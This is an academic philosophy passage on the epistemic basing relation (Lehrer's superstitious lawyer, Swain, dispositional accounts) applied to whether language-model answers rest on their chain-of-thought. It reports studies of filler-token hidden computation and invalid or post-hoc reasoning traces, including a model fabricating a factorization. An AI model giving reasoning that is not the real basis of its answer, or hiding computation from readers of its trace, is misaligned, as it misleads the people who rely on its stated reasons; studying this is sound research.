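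Ye discusses a related regress. On her view, a belief is properly based on R only if the person is justified in believing that R supports it, and that second belief seems to need justification too. She replies that the regress ends with basic rules such as modus ponens, which people are justified in accepting without further reasons. This may stop the regress of justifications, but Carroll's problem arises even when every belief is justified. Ye's better defence is that the belief about support explains why the premises have their effect, rather than being another premise. Similarly, the engineers' work explains why pressing a mouse button has its effect, although the engineers don't press it.

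Boghossian avoids the regress in another way. He explains taking as following a rule, and leaves the notion of following a rule unanalysed. But as Titus and Carter complain, he doesn't explain how a person who follows a rule differs from a computer that merely runs a program. That is a serious gap if we want to apply the condition to a network.

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum drop the taking condition for basic inferences. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, set out their definition, on which a transition from one mental state to another is an inference just when

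1. both states are discursive, which roughly means that they are built from parts as sentences are,
2. a rule built into the mind's architecture leads from states with the structure of the first to states with the structure of the second, and
3. no intervening factor is responsible for the transition.

A person can meet these conditions without holding any view about her reasons, so they don't start a regress. Plantinga's example doesn't meet them, because no rule leads from the belief that he sees Sylvia to the belief that his leg hurts, and because the first belief causes the second only through the scald.

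To be "built into the architecture" in the sense used here, a rule must describe every transition within its scope in a world where the system makes no performance errors. A system can have a rule and usually break it, or conform to a rule without having it, so counting how often a network judges factorized numbers correctly isn't enough to show whether it has a rule about factorizations. Gottlieb and colleagues doubt that language models make inferences at all, but this definition leaves open the possibility that they do.

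### Text that only makes room for computation

Some deviant causal routes are specific to neural networks. Suppose a model answers correctly after a chain of thought that contains 7 × 13, but incorrectly if we delete the chain. The chain affected the answer, but perhaps only through its length, because every token before the answer gives the network another position at which to compute, whatever the token is.

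Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that this can happen. They trained a tiny network with 34 million parameters from scratch on 10 million examples. In the main task, the network received a list of short strings of digits and had to determine whether any three of them added up to zero in every place, counting only the last digit of each sum. Half of the training examples included written working, and the other half had a row of dots instead. On lists of twelve strings, the network was right 100% of the time when dots came before its answer. Networks that had to answer immediately were right 66% of the time, close to chance on this task, even though they trained for five times as many passes through the data.

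The question causes the activations at the dots, which in turn cause the answer. The model can add a pair of strings at one dot's position, and a later layer can check whether a third string completes the sum. The dots help cause the right answer, but they have no content that could be a reason for it.

The network needed special training to do this. When Pfau and colleagues trained it only on examples with dots, it did no better than a network that answered immediately. It also failed in eight of nine runs when its training examples included written reasoning whose steps depended on earlier steps, as they do in most human reasoning. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with dots than without them.

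That is no longer true of some of the largest models. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (one trillion). Neither had been specially trained with dots, although each prompt included five examples that contained filler. On systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gains were smaller on some other tasks, and a third large model, Qwen 3, hardly gained at all.

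Brauer and colleagues also tested what the networks were doing at the filler positions, using 409 pairs of equation problems with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. They replaced the data the network had stored at the filler positions in one problem with the data from the other. The answer changed 35% of the time but became the other problem's answer only 6% of the time. On average, however, the other problem's answer rose from about 236th place to 15th in the model's ranking of candidates, so the stored data carried information about the particular problem.

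An answer that follows a row of dots may therefore be based on an internal state, as in case D. The same could be true of an answer that follows a written factorization. If the network uses those positions for other work, the answer may be based on that work and not on 7 × 13. Brauer and colleagues could look for the hidden values because they chose tasks whose intermediate steps are single numbers or names. Most reasoning is harder to divide up this way, and they examined the internal states of only a few models.

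### Traces from the wrong problem

Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University trained networks on meaningful reasoning text from the wrong problems. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained networks with half a billion parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a path. The trace recorded, cell by cell, how a standard search algorithm had explored the maze. For some networks, they swapped the traces between mazes, so that each maze came with a trace from a different one. These networks found paths about as well as those trained on correct traces, and did better on kinds of maze not in the training data. *Position* (2025), from the same group, suggests that the traces help because they give the network a consistent pattern to fit, rather than because of their meaning.

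The group's later work with other researchers complicates this picture. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained networks with 124 million parameters on artificial word problems that take up to 15 operations to solve. A program generates the problems, so another program can check every step of a trace. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A network that always answered "0" would score about 15%.

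| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Lightly shuffled (10%) | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| More heavily shuffled (30%) | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

Swapped traces appear harmless in the first column only because it includes many short problems. The network trained on them solved nearly every problem of up to four operations but only about a fifth of those with 15. So it could probably answer the short problems without using a trace, while on the long ones it mattered that the trace belonged to the problem. Light shuffling didn't lower accuracy, although none of the shuffled traces passed the check. This is weak evidence that a trace's content doesn't matter, since a trace with a few jumbled tokens may still contain most of the right quantities.

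Even the network trained on valid traces often wrote invalid ones. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of its correct answers came with a trace that failed the check. But an answer can be based on a bad reason, so an invalid trace doesn't show that the answer was based on something else.

Both studies also changed the training data, so they compared different networks. Although a network trained on swapped traces has to answer without using their content, one trained on valid traces may still use the content of its own. The networks were also small and trained on only one kind of task. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers on both sides of the debate accept that negative findings about such models may not hold for the newest commercial ones.

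When a network gives the right answer after an irrelevant trace, either the question may have led to the answer while the trace did nothing, or the trace may have helped without being a reason for the answer. Kambhampati compares reasoning text to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, when the words hardly matter. If he is right, the text contributes to the answer in the same way that Adede's remark contributed to So-Hyun's belief about the dog.

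### Copying the answer

A chain of thought can also help because it already contains the answer. In a variant of case B, the user remarks that 91 is not prime, and before its final answer the model writes, "Since 91 = 7 × 13, it is not prime." It writes "not prime" because of the remark, and a later step copies those words into the final answer. The network locates the words to copy by the nearby multiplication sign.

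In this example the factorization is a cause of the answer, because if we replaced it with a comment about the weather, the network might fail to find the verdict and answer wrongly. But the factorization only marks where the verdict is. The main causal path runs from the user's remark to the written verdict, and then to the final answer.

Copying is sometimes acceptable. If the model had written "not prime" because of the factorization, the final answer would rest indirectly on the factorization. A person's belief can rest on a calculation in the same way when she reads the result from her notes.

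To tell these possibilities apart, we need to change the text's meaning separately from its other features. If the answer is based on the factorization, a paraphrase such as "seven thirteens are ninety-one" should leave it unchanged, while a change of meaning should alter it in the way the new meaning requires. The changed text should be the same length as the original, because a shorter text might alter the answer only by leaving less room for computation.

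The copying model fails both tests. The paraphrase has no multiplication sign, so it may change the model's answer. If we replace the factorization of 91 with "119 = 7 × 17", which is true but irrelevant, the answer stays the same. If we keep the original factorization but change the verdict beside it to "it is prime", the model answers "prime".

Yes-or-no questions suit such tests poorly because any disturbance can flip the answer, so numerical answers are better. In one of Puduppully and colleagues' problems, the last step multiplies 21 by 16 and gets 14, since all the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Suppose we change the 16 to 15 in the step before and let the model continue. If the answer rests on that step, it should change to 16, the remainder for 21 times 15. Checking for that specific number matters because, in Brauer and colleagues' experiment, most of the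 answers that changed did not become the other problem's answer.

The tests give the right result for Plantinga as well. If he had seen someone else who startled him just as much, he would still have believed that his leg hurt, so the content of his belief about Sylvia was irrelevant. But the woman in the hot room might pass the tests. If she had thought the room was cold, she would have stayed calm and dry, and believed that she was not perspiring. So passing the tests is good evidence, but not proof, that an answer is based on a reason.

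### The repairs applied to the copied answer

The copying model has a stable habit of copying a verdict that appears near a multiplication sign, and the factorization causes the answer through this habit. If this habit is a cognitive trait, Turri's account wrongly implies that the factorization is a basis for the answer. Turri could reply that a cognitive trait has to respond to what a reason means. That would exclude the copying, but it would add a condition about content to an account that was supposed to explain basing in terms of habits.

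Neta's account excludes the copying, because the factorization would have its effect whether or not anything in the model treated it as justifying the answer. But the account is hard to apply in other cases, because the word "since" in the model's sentence might express the required thought or might be there only because such sentences usually contain it.

On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's definition, a model would infer its answer from the factorization if it used a rule that leads from "7 × 13 = 91" to "91 is not prime". The copying model doesn't use such a rule here, even if it has one. At most, it uses a rule that leads from a written verdict to the same verdict, so the factorization is not a premise.

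Ye's account also gives the right result, and it suggests a further experiment. The model may well believe, in the working sense, that a factorization shows that a number is not prime, since it would probably answer that way if we asked, but this belief is not why the factorization leads to the answer. To check this, we would have to find the internal state behind the belief, alter it, and measure again how much replacing the factorization changes the probability of "not prime". The effect should shrink or disappear if the answer was based on the factorization, but it should stay the same in the copying model, because the multiplication sign would still mark the verdict.

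## Lehrer's lawyer and reasons that cause nothing

Plantinga's spilled tea shows that a reason can cause a belief without being its basis. In 1971 Keith Lehrer tried to show that a reason can also be the basis of a belief without causing it. The title of his paper uses the term "gypsy lawyer", but recent writers call the character the superstitious lawyer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case as follows. All the evidence indicates that a lawyer's client committed the first seven of eight murders, and everyone believes that he committed the eighth as well. But the lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards. The cards indicate that his client is innocent of the eighth murder, so the lawyer comes to believe this. He then goes back to the evidence and finds a very complicated line of reasoning which shows that his client did not commit the eighth murder, and he sees that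 the reasoning is correct.

The reasoning doesn't move him, however. The murders are so horrible that the lawyer, like everyone else, badly wants to believe that the police have the killer of all eight victims. Only his faith in the cards is strong enough to overcome this wish. Without that faith, he would think his client guilty. Lehrer nevertheless holds that the lawyer knows his client is innocent, and that the reasoning is what gives him this knowledge.

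We can set out the argument like this:

1. The lawyer knows that his client is innocent of the eighth murder.
2. A person knows something only if her belief is based on a good reason.
3. The lawyer's only good reason is the complicated line of reasoning.
4. That reasoning neither produced his belief nor sustains it.
5. So a belief can be based on a reason that neither produced nor sustains it.

The argument is valid, so anyone who holds the causal view has to reject a premise. Some philosophers accept Lehrer's verdict and change their account of basing to fit it. Marshall Swain counts some reasons that would have caused the belief as bases for it, and Korcz does the same for some reasons that the person judges to be good.

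### Whether the lawyer knows

Most causal theorists deny that the lawyer knows. Alvin Goldman wrote in 1979 that, to the extent that he clearly imagines the lawyer's belief depending solely on the cards, "it seems intuitively wrong to say that he knows". Robert Audi gave reasons for this intuition in his 1983 objections, which Korcz sets out. If the cards had indicated guilt, the lawyer would have believed his client guilty, despite his excellent evidence. If the client had been guilty and the cards had still indicated innocence, the lawyer would have believed him innocent. If the cards had pointed to the client's spouse, the lawyer would have believed that the spouse was the killer. Audi's underlying thought is that when good evidence justifies someone's belief, it can't be mere luck that she doesn't believe something false instead.

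Korcz replies that these objections all depend on the cards being unreliable. We could suppose instead that the cards are completely reliable and that the lawyer knows this, in which case the reasoning would simply make his belief better justified. This removes the luck, but it also gives the lawyer a second good reason for his belief, the cards, and this one does cause it. He could know that his client is innocent from the cards alone, so his knowledge would no longer show that the reasoning was a basis. Korcz then has to rely on the claim, which causal theorists dispute, that the lawyer's sincere recognition of the reasoning as support indicates that his belief is based on it.

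In *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, Bondy and Carter argue only that the lawyer's belief is doxastically justified, and concede that he may not have knowledge. He could easily have drawn a different card, and on one common view, people don't know something if they could easily have been wrong about it. Bondy and Carter compare him to people in a well-known example who look at a real barn in an area full of fake barn fronts. Those people have good grounds for believing that it is a barn, but their belief is true by luck.

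They argue that the lawyer infers his client's innocence from the evidence, and that inferring a conclusion from premises is enough to base a belief in the conclusion on those premises. On their account, a person makes an inference when she believes that her belief in the premises is a good reason for her belief in the conclusion. The lawyer believes this about his evidence, whether or not the evidence has any effect on him.

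Bondy and Carter also offer a simpler example, in which a lawyer works for a cabal of brain scientists. She has good evidence that her client is innocent, recognizes through careful reasoning that it is good, and is convinced that it supports her belief. But the scientists have made it impossible for such evidence to affect what she believes about the client's guilt. Bondy and Carter think she has plainly drawn an inference, and they challenge causal theorists to explain why it should matter that the evidence has no effect on her belief.

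One answer is that this isn't a normal inference. The example leaves out what does cause her belief. Suppose the scientists implanted it after tossing a coin to choose between innocence and guilt. If the coin had landed the other way, she would have believed her client was guilty while looking at what she recognized as good evidence of his innocence. In this version, her belief in his innocence seems no better based than Miss Not's. Bondy and Carter add that she would make the evidence effective if she could. She might want this only as protection against future mistakes, but the natural reading is that she wants to believe because of the evidence and can't.

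Schönherr (2022), in *Doxastic justification through dispositions to cause*, thinks the two sides are bound to remain deadlocked over this case. Anyone who accepts Lehrer's verdict must say the lawyer's belief is justified despite his luck and his trust in tarot. Causal theorists treat those flaws as grounds for rejecting the verdict.

### Having a proof and believing because of it

If the lawyer doesn't know that his client is innocent, we should still explain why some people think he does. The simplest explanation is that they mistake his propositional justification for doxastic justification. His proof gives him excellent reason to believe that his client is innocent, and it is easy to confuse having that reason with having a justified belief.

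Bondy and Carter object that in standard examples of propositional justification without doxastic justification, the person disregards her good evidence or fails to appreciate it, whereas the lawyer appreciates his. This difference makes him a better thinker than Miss Not, but his belief may still be based on the cards.

Some of the standard examples are also closer to the lawyer than this objection suggests. In *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?*, Silva discusses Henry, who understands several compelling arguments for the theory of evolution but stubbornly refuses to accept it. He finally believes it when his tarot reader tells him it is true. Epistemologists use examples like this to support the view that a justified belief must be based on good reasons. Henry does understand the arguments, though he may not go as far as the lawyer, who sees that his reasoning proves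 the point.

Silva thinks that Henry's belief could be justified, and he argues by analogy with action. Jack feeds some starving children only so that he can later extract mildly exploitative favours from them. Feeding them is morally permissible, although he deserves no praise for his motive. Similarly, Silva suggests, a belief can be permissible, and in that sense justified, even if the person holds it for a bad reason. If he is right, we can agree with Bondy and Carter that the lawyer's belief is justified without giving up the causal view, because a justified belief need not be based on the reasons that justify it.

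The analogy is debatable, because feeding the children helps them whatever Jack's motive is, while it is less obvious that we can assess a belief apart from the person's reasons for it. Even if the analogy holds, it doesn't threaten the second premise of Lehrer's argument, which concerns knowledge. Silva accepts that knowledge must be based on good reasons, since a belief held only for bad reasons is true by accident. He therefore gives causal theorists another reason to say that the lawyer doesn't know.

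### Whether the reasoning is really idle

People who find a proof of something they already believe usually come to believe it partly because of the proof, and readers of Lehrer's story may assume that this happens to the lawyer. Mittag (2002), in *On the Causal-Doxastic Theory of the Basing Relation*, suggests that readers may make the same assumption about a similar case from Korcz, who presents and evaluates the case before stipulating that the reasoning has no causal role. By then, readers may have approved of a lawyer whose reasoning does sustain his belief, and that judgment is compatible with the causal view.

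Lehrer's story is consistent with the reasoning helping to sustain the lawyer's belief. He would think his client guilty without the cards, and he would still think him innocent without the reasoning. Both could be true if the cards overcame his wish and the reasoning then began to support his belief alongside them. We could test this by telling the lawyer that his reasoning contains a mistake. If he became even slightly less confident, the reasoning was probably helping to sustain his belief. If the reasoning did nothing to sustain it, it is much harder to accept that he believes in his client's innocence because of that reasoning.

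Writers also disagree about what the lawyer would be like without his faith in the cards. In the version above, he would see that the reasoning was correct but remain unconvinced. In Schönherr's version, he would be unable to appreciate the evidence correctly. His faith would then enable him to see the force of the proof, and the proof could support his belief in the ordinary way.

Lehrer's argument needs the stranger version, in which the lawyer could accept every premise, see that they prove his client innocent, and still believe him guilty. It is doubtful that anyone could be in this state. If the lawyer told us, "These facts prove that he is innocent, but he is guilty," we would suspect that he hadn't grasped the proof. Or we might think he knew deep down that his client was innocent but couldn't face it, in which case the evidence would already be supporting a belief he was suppressing.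 People are often irrational, but usually in one of these more familiar ways.

### An ability to defend the claim

Another explanation of Lehrer's verdict is that we confuse the lawyer's ability to defend his claim with his reason for believing it. He can prove in court that his client is innocent, and a juror who followed the proof could come to know it. Mittag notes that Lehrer's 1971 argument required the lawyer to have a correct answer to the question "How do you know that p?" But that question is about the lawyer as well as his client's innocence, so an honest and complete answer would mention the cards.

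Audi similarly objects that the lawyer is merely rationalizing. Korcz replies that the lawyer may have no doubts about the reasoning and no dissatisfaction with his original reasons, so he need not be rationalizing. This reply works only if rationalizing requires such doubt or dissatisfaction, and in the everyday sense it doesn't. Miss Not, for example, could have been fully confident when she cited the fingerprints to the journalist and still have been rationalizing.

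William Alston warned against confusing being justified in a belief with the activity of justifying it. Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, quotes this warning and rejects it. He argues that being justified is ordinarily a matter of being able to defend the belief adequately when asked. People asked why they believe something usually consider the evidence rather than their own psychology, and they commit themselves to the reasons they give. For example, we might ask someone whether she is really willing to base her belief in a suspect's innocence on the word of a convicted felon, as if the choice were hers.

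This suggests that Lehrer's lawyer could make the reasoning his basis by sincerely relying on it in court. But someone committed to a reason is presumably prepared to reconsider the belief if the reason fails. If the prosecutor refuted his argument, the lawyer would still believe that his client was innocent, because of the cards. So it is hard to see how he could have committed himself to the reasoning.

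### The lawyer and case B

In case B, the user's remark that 91 is not prime corresponds to the cards, and the factorization the model writes after answering corresponds to the complicated reasoning. In both cases, a sound argument supports a true conclusion but did not produce it. Audi's first objection may also apply here. If the user had remarked that 91 is prime, the model might have agreed, even if it could factorize the number. The model also understands the argument in some sense, if it can check the multiplication and explain why a number with such factors isn't prime.

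There is nothing strange about a language model writing a proof too late to affect its answer, so the doubt about whether anyone could be like the lawyer does not apply to models. That doubt arises because it is hard to imagine a person who grasps a proof and is unaffected by it.

Both the lawyer and the model already had an answer when they produced their arguments. In Korcz's telling, the cards have convinced the lawyer before he searches the evidence for an argument that he can present in court. His search is still independent because it could have failed. If his client had been guilty, there would have been no sound argument to find, and a competent lawyer would probably have noticed.

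A model may not be constrained in this way, as GPT-4's false factorization of 9677 suggests. We could test whether a model is more like the lawyer by telling it, falsely, that 97 is not prime and seeing whether it admits that it can find no factors or makes some up. If it tends to make them up, the fact that it wrote an argument about 91 is no sign that it examined the question. The argument would still be valid, and a reader could check it.

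The timing matters more, because Lehrer says that the reasoning gives the lawyer knowledge, and so his claim is about the lawyer after he has found it. Between consulting the cards and going back to the evidence, the lawyer has only the cards. The model's first answer in case B belongs to the same stage, because the model has not yet written the factorization and, by stipulation, nothing representing it influenced the answer. So even if Lehrer is right about the lawyer, it doesn't follow that this answer was based on the factorization. At most, his argument could apply to the model's continuing disposition to answer "not prime" once 7 × 13 is in the conversation.

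Schönherr quotes an example from Neta that is closer to the moment at which the model answers. Toshiro watches a CNN report that Russian forces have bombed civilian targets in Syria. He trusts CNN on such matters and thinks the report justifies believing that the bombing happened. But subliminal messages from his television make him believe this a few milliseconds before he finishes taking in the report. They also give him a temporary aphasia that prevents him from combining the report with his trust in CNN to draw any conclusion. The content of the messages would itself justify his belief, just as a user's remark can be decent evidence about a number. If asked for his reason, Toshiro would presumably cite the report, and he would be wrong about why he believes the bombing happened.

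Toshiro at least has the report and thinks it supports his belief. A defender of Lehrer who wants to count 7 × 13 as a basis of the model's first answer might have to say that being able to produce a reason is as good as already having it.

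## Counterfactual and dispositional views of basing

Marshall Swain accepted Lehrer's verdict that the superstitious lawyer's belief is based on his complicated reasoning, but he wanted to keep the link between basing and causation. He therefore counted a reason as a basis if it either causes the belief or, in a special sense, would have caused it. He called a reason that only would have caused the belief a pseudo-overdeterminant.

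In ordinary overdetermination, two causes both operate, and either would be enough by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the middle, where either the corner legs or the middle leg could hold the table up alone. A pseudo-overdeterminant is roughly like a middle leg that is a millimetre too short to reach the floor. It bears no weight, but it would if someone sawed off the other legs.

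### Swain's definitions

In Swain's 1981 definition, c and e are events that actually occur. Here, c is a person's having a reason and e is her believing something. Then c counts as a pseudo-overdeterminant of e if and only if

1. c does not cause e, and
2. there is a set D of actual events such that
   - (a) all the events in D help to cause e, and
   - (b) if none of them had happened, while c and e still had, a causal chain would have led from c to e, with c causally prior to e.

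Clause 1 excludes reasons that already cause the belief, including ordinary overdeterminants. Clause 2(a) identifies the belief's actual causes. In clause 2(b), we imagine that those causes are absent but the reason and the belief remain.

Swain then defines basing. A person's belief is based on a set of reasons at time t if and only if she holds the belief at t and, for every reason in the set,

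- she has the reason at t or had it earlier, and
- her having it causes or pseudo-overdetermines the belief, or does the same for another reason that is itself a basis of the belief, and so on along the chain.

A person need only have had the reason at some time, so forgotten evidence can be a basis. The last condition covers the early steps of a long argument, which McCain's account leaves out.

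In the lawyer's case, c is his grasp of the complicated reasoning, e is his belief that his client is innocent, and D contains his belief about what the cards indicate. Suppose he had never formed the belief about the cards but still had the reasoning and believed his client was innocent. He couldn't then have had his strong wish to believe his client guilty, because without the belief about the cards to overcome it, the wish would have prevented him from believing his client was innocent. Since only the wish stopped the reasoning from having an effect, the reasoning would have caused his belief in his client's innocence. The reasoning is therefore a pseudo-overdeterminant, and Swain concludes that the belief is based on it.

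Swain gets his result by supposing that the lawyer still holds the belief without the cards and asking what would then have caused it. This is different from asking whether the reasoning would have caused the belief if the cards had been absent. It wouldn't have, since Lehrer says that without his faith in the cards the lawyer would think his client guilty. Korcz separates the two questions with another example. If the actual cause of someone's belief had been absent, she might have acted differently, and a bus might have run her over before she formed the belief. Her other reason could still meet Swain's definition.

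*Epistemic Reasons II* points out that Swain's theory is causal only if causation consists in counterfactual dependence, as Swain thought. Otherwise the theory joins two different relations with an "or". Few philosophers now accept that analysis of causation, so a defender of Swain has to explain why a belief can be based on a reason that did not help cause it, as well as on reasons that did.

### Which changes to allow

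The test is very easy to pass because it assumes that the person still has the belief. Bondy and Carter restate the condition in terms of close possible worlds, the ways things might have been that are most similar to how they actually are. On this condition, a reason is a basis for a belief if it causes the belief in the close worlds where the actual cause is missing but the person still has both the reason and the belief. Bondy and Carter credit the condition to Swain and to Bondy's 2016 work, and acknowledge that most philosophers reject it.

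Bondy and Carter apply this condition to the debasing demon, which makes someone believe something for a bad reason and later makes him think that he believed it for a good one. If we take away the bad reason and keep the belief and the good reason, the good reason will cause the belief. The condition therefore counts the belief as now well based, so the demon has failed. Bondy and Carter count this against the demon, but we could equally count it against the condition. Miss Not's belief might also meet the condition. If we take away Mansour's suspicious looks and keep her belief and the trial evidence, the evidence is the obvious remaining cause. Swain would then have to say that she based her belief on evidence she ignored.

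Joseph Tolliver's pendulum case, which both Korcz and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discuss, raises a similar problem. A physics student measures a pendulum, finds that its length is L, and calculates that its period, the time it takes to complete a swing, must be P. She knows that a pendulum of length L has period P and that one of period P has length L. Her belief about the period is based on her belief about the length, not the other way round. But suppose she had held both beliefs without the measurement causing her belief about the length. According to Tolliver, her belief about the period would then have caused her belief about the length. Swain's definition therefore makes each belief a basis of the other.

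One reply is to restrict the changes we may make to the student's situation. To get from the period to the length, she would have to make an inference she has not made. If we don't allow new inferences, her belief about the period is no longer a pseudo-overdeterminant. The same restriction excludes Miss Not, who never drew a conclusion from the evidence. The lawyer still meets the condition, because he has already followed his reasoning to its conclusion.

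Korcz doubts that any such restriction will be enough. He describes a doubtful lawyer who has evidence that her client couldn't have obtained the murder weapon. The cards persuade her that he is innocent, but solely because of his character, so she dismisses the evidence about the weapon. Her belief clearly isn't based on that evidence. Without the cards, however, she wouldn't doubt the evidence, and it would lead her to believe he is innocent. Swain could insist that the doubt should stay, but then it would need a new cause or none, which seems a bigger change than letting it go. Korcz suspects that someone could adapt the example to defeat any new rule about what must stay the same.

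The rule against new inferences may handle this case if the doubtful lawyer never concluded from the evidence that her client was innocent. But if a pseudo-overdeterminant must be a reason from which someone has already drawn the conclusion, then drawing the conclusion seems to be what makes it their reason, and what would have happened without the cards adds little to the explanation.

Jonathan Kvanvig raised a different difficulty. Suppose that the lawyer has also consulted a fortune teller, who would have convinced him if the cards had not. Without the cards, the fortune teller would cause the belief, and the reasoning still would not. Korcz accepts Kvanvig's remedy, which is to imagine the fortune teller gone too. But Kvanvig also imagines that without the cards the lawyer would have read a newspaper story claiming that his client was innocent. Korcz replies that this story is irrelevant,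 because Swain's test concerns the lawyer's actual situation with as few changes as possible, and in that situation he hasn't read the story.

### Dispositions to give up a belief

On the dispositional account, as Bondy summarizes it, a belief is based on a reason if and only if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief when she loses the reason. What would have caused the belief without its actual cause doesn't matter. Evans (2013), in *The problem of the basing relation*, develops such an account from the everyday observation that beliefs stand or fall with their bases.

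The account gives good results in several familiar cases. The lawyer would keep his belief if his reasoning turned out to be mistaken, so the belief isn't based on that reasoning. If Plantinga learned that the woman he saw wasn't Sylvia, his leg would still hurt and he would still believe that it did. The account also explains why Miss Not's belief becomes well based when she reviews her notes.

A disposition of this kind need not involve one belief causing another. The dissertation *Epistemic Reasons and the Basing Relation* (2001) considers the view that a single mental state contains all of a person's background beliefs. These beliefs don't causally sustain one another, but some can still depend on others, in that the person would not hold one without the other. The dissertation ends with a mixed theory, on which basing is causal for beliefs a person is actively thinking about and dispositional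 for the rest. The same division suits a language model. Its weights store together what it has learned about 91, 7 and 13, and it may be impossible to separate this into parts and find that one sustains another. When the model answers a question, however, its activations occur one after another, and we can ask which of them led to the answer.

Blake-Turner's *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons* describes a richer disposition, treating something as a good reason. Someone who does this is disposed to cite the reason when asked and, other things equal, to drop the belief if she gets evidence against the reason or learns that it doesn't support the belief. In case B, the model is disposed to cite 7 × 13 but may not be disposed to drop its answer if it got evidence against that factorization. The second disposition is better evidence of basing, because a model can easily cite a reason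 that its answer doesn't depend on.

Even a model that drops its answer may do so for the wrong reason. Blake-Turner uses an example from Ernest Sosa in which someone drops a fragile vase, and a demon who hates to see fragile things hit the floor destroys it with a ray at the moment of impact. The vase breaks when dropped, as fragile things do, but the ray breaks it, not its fragility. Similarly, suppose a user tells a model that 7 × 13 isn't 91 and the model withdraws its claim that 91 is not prime. It may withdraw claims whenever a user objects. To check, we could have the user object just as firmly to something irrelevant and see whether the model still withdraws the claim.

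Blake-Turner notes that to explain basing with dispositions, we need to know when a belief manifests the right disposition and when it merely fits it, which looks much like the original problem of deviant causal chains. One reply is that this distinction applies to vases as well as beliefs, so we can rely on it before we have a theory of basing. Vahid, in *Dispositions and the problem of the basing relation*, also argues against using dispositions to exclude deviant chains, though he then suggests his own dispositional account.

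### Masked dispositions

A glass wrapped in foam is fragile, but it won't break if we drop it, because the foam masks its fragility. In *The Semantics and Ontology of Dispositions*, Mellor replaces the simple conditionals that statements about dispositions seem to imply, because of objections to those conditionals. So the dispositional account can't just be that a belief is based on a reason if the person would give up the belief without the reason.

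McCain's Sally would keep her belief even without her good reasons for it, because she also strongly wishes it to be true. A dispositional theorist can say that she is disposed to give up the belief if she loses those reasons, but that her wish masks this disposition. The evidence for this is that without the wish she would still believe, and her belief would then depend on her reasons. There is no such evidence that the lawyer's faith in the cards masks a similar disposition in him, because without that faith he would stop believing even though he still had his reasoning.

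Taking away Sally's wish might change how she uses her reasons, whereas unwrapping the glass doesn't make it fragile. Perhaps she ignores her reasons as long as she has the wish and turns to them only when it goes. Philosophers call a disposition finkish if the event that would reveal it also removes it, and there are reverse cases in which the event creates the disposition. *In defence of causal bases* (2008) describes finkish cases as one of the most serious objections to defining dispositions by conditionals, and argues that every disposition has a causal basis, which for a glass would be something like its molecular structure. If that is right, Sally's disposition depends on what her mind is like while she still has the wish. Taking the wish away gives us evidence about that disposition, but the evidence could be misleading.

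### Two questions about a missing cause

Whether a belief or an answer "depends on" a reason can mean two things:

- **Loss:** if the reason were lost and everything else stayed in place, would the answer change?
- **Replacement:** if the actual cause had been absent, would the reason have produced the answer?

Kvanvig's lamp example shows how the answers can differ. A timer turns a lamp on at seven o'clock, and someone in the room would have switched it on if the timer had failed. The lamp would still have come on if she had left the room, so the answer to the loss question about her is no, but the answer to the replacement question is yes. The timer, not her readiness, turned on the lamp. For Lehrer's lawyer, the answer to both questions about the reasoning is no.

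The dispositional account starts from the loss question. Swain's theory starts from something close to the replacement question, with the belief held fixed. Answering either question does not directly show whether the reason contributes to the belief now.

Suppose we ask a model whether 91 is prime. Its context may contain the user's remark that 91 is not prime, the factorization 7 × 13 = 91, both, or neither. The following invented numbers give the probability that the model answers "not prime", averaged over many wordings of the question.

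| | With factorization | Without factorization |
|---|---|---|
| With remark | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Without remark | 0.93 | 0.40 |

Removing the factorization lowers the probability by only 0.02 when the remark is present, but adding it raises the probability by 0.53 when the remark is absent. From both comparisons, we know that the factorization could produce the answer, but not whether it helped when the remark was also present. The first comparison alone might suggest that the factorization hardly matters, and the second alone that it produced the answer.

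Two networks that would give this table show why. The first adds up the support for "not prime", with 10 points from the remark and 9 from the factorization. The total determines the probability, which is 0.40 for 0 points, 0.93 for 9, 0.95 for 10 and 0.97 for 19. When both are in the context, both contribute, but the probability rises very little after 10 points because it is already near its maximum.

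The second network follows the remark whenever it recognizes it and otherwise uses the factorization, if there is one. Suppose it recognizes the remark in 96% of the wordings and then answers "not prime" with probability 0.97. In the other 4% it behaves as if there were no remark. The top row of the table should then be

- with the factorization: 0.96 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.93 ≈ 0.97
- without it: 0.96 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.40 ≈ 0.95

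The bottom row is the same by construction, so the two networks give the same table to two decimal places. But in the first network the factorization is always a joint cause of the answer, while in the second the remark nearly always pre-empts the factorization, as the timer pre-empts the person in the room.

We could distinguish these two networks by looking at each wording separately. Removing the factorization lowers the probability slightly for every wording in the first network, but usually makes no difference in the second. This test works only because the first network's probability still rises slightly between 10 and 19 points. If it levelled off completely at 10, removing the factorization would make no difference in the first network either, and for most wordings we could no longer tell from the outputs which kind of network we had.

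We would then need evidence from inside the network. In the first network, removing the factorization cuts the total from 19 points to 10, even if the probability stays the same. In the second, when the network has recognized the remark, nothing that leads to the answer changes. Researchers would therefore have to find the activations that carry support for "not prime" and measure them with the remark present. This would be harder in a real network, which may not collect its support in one place.

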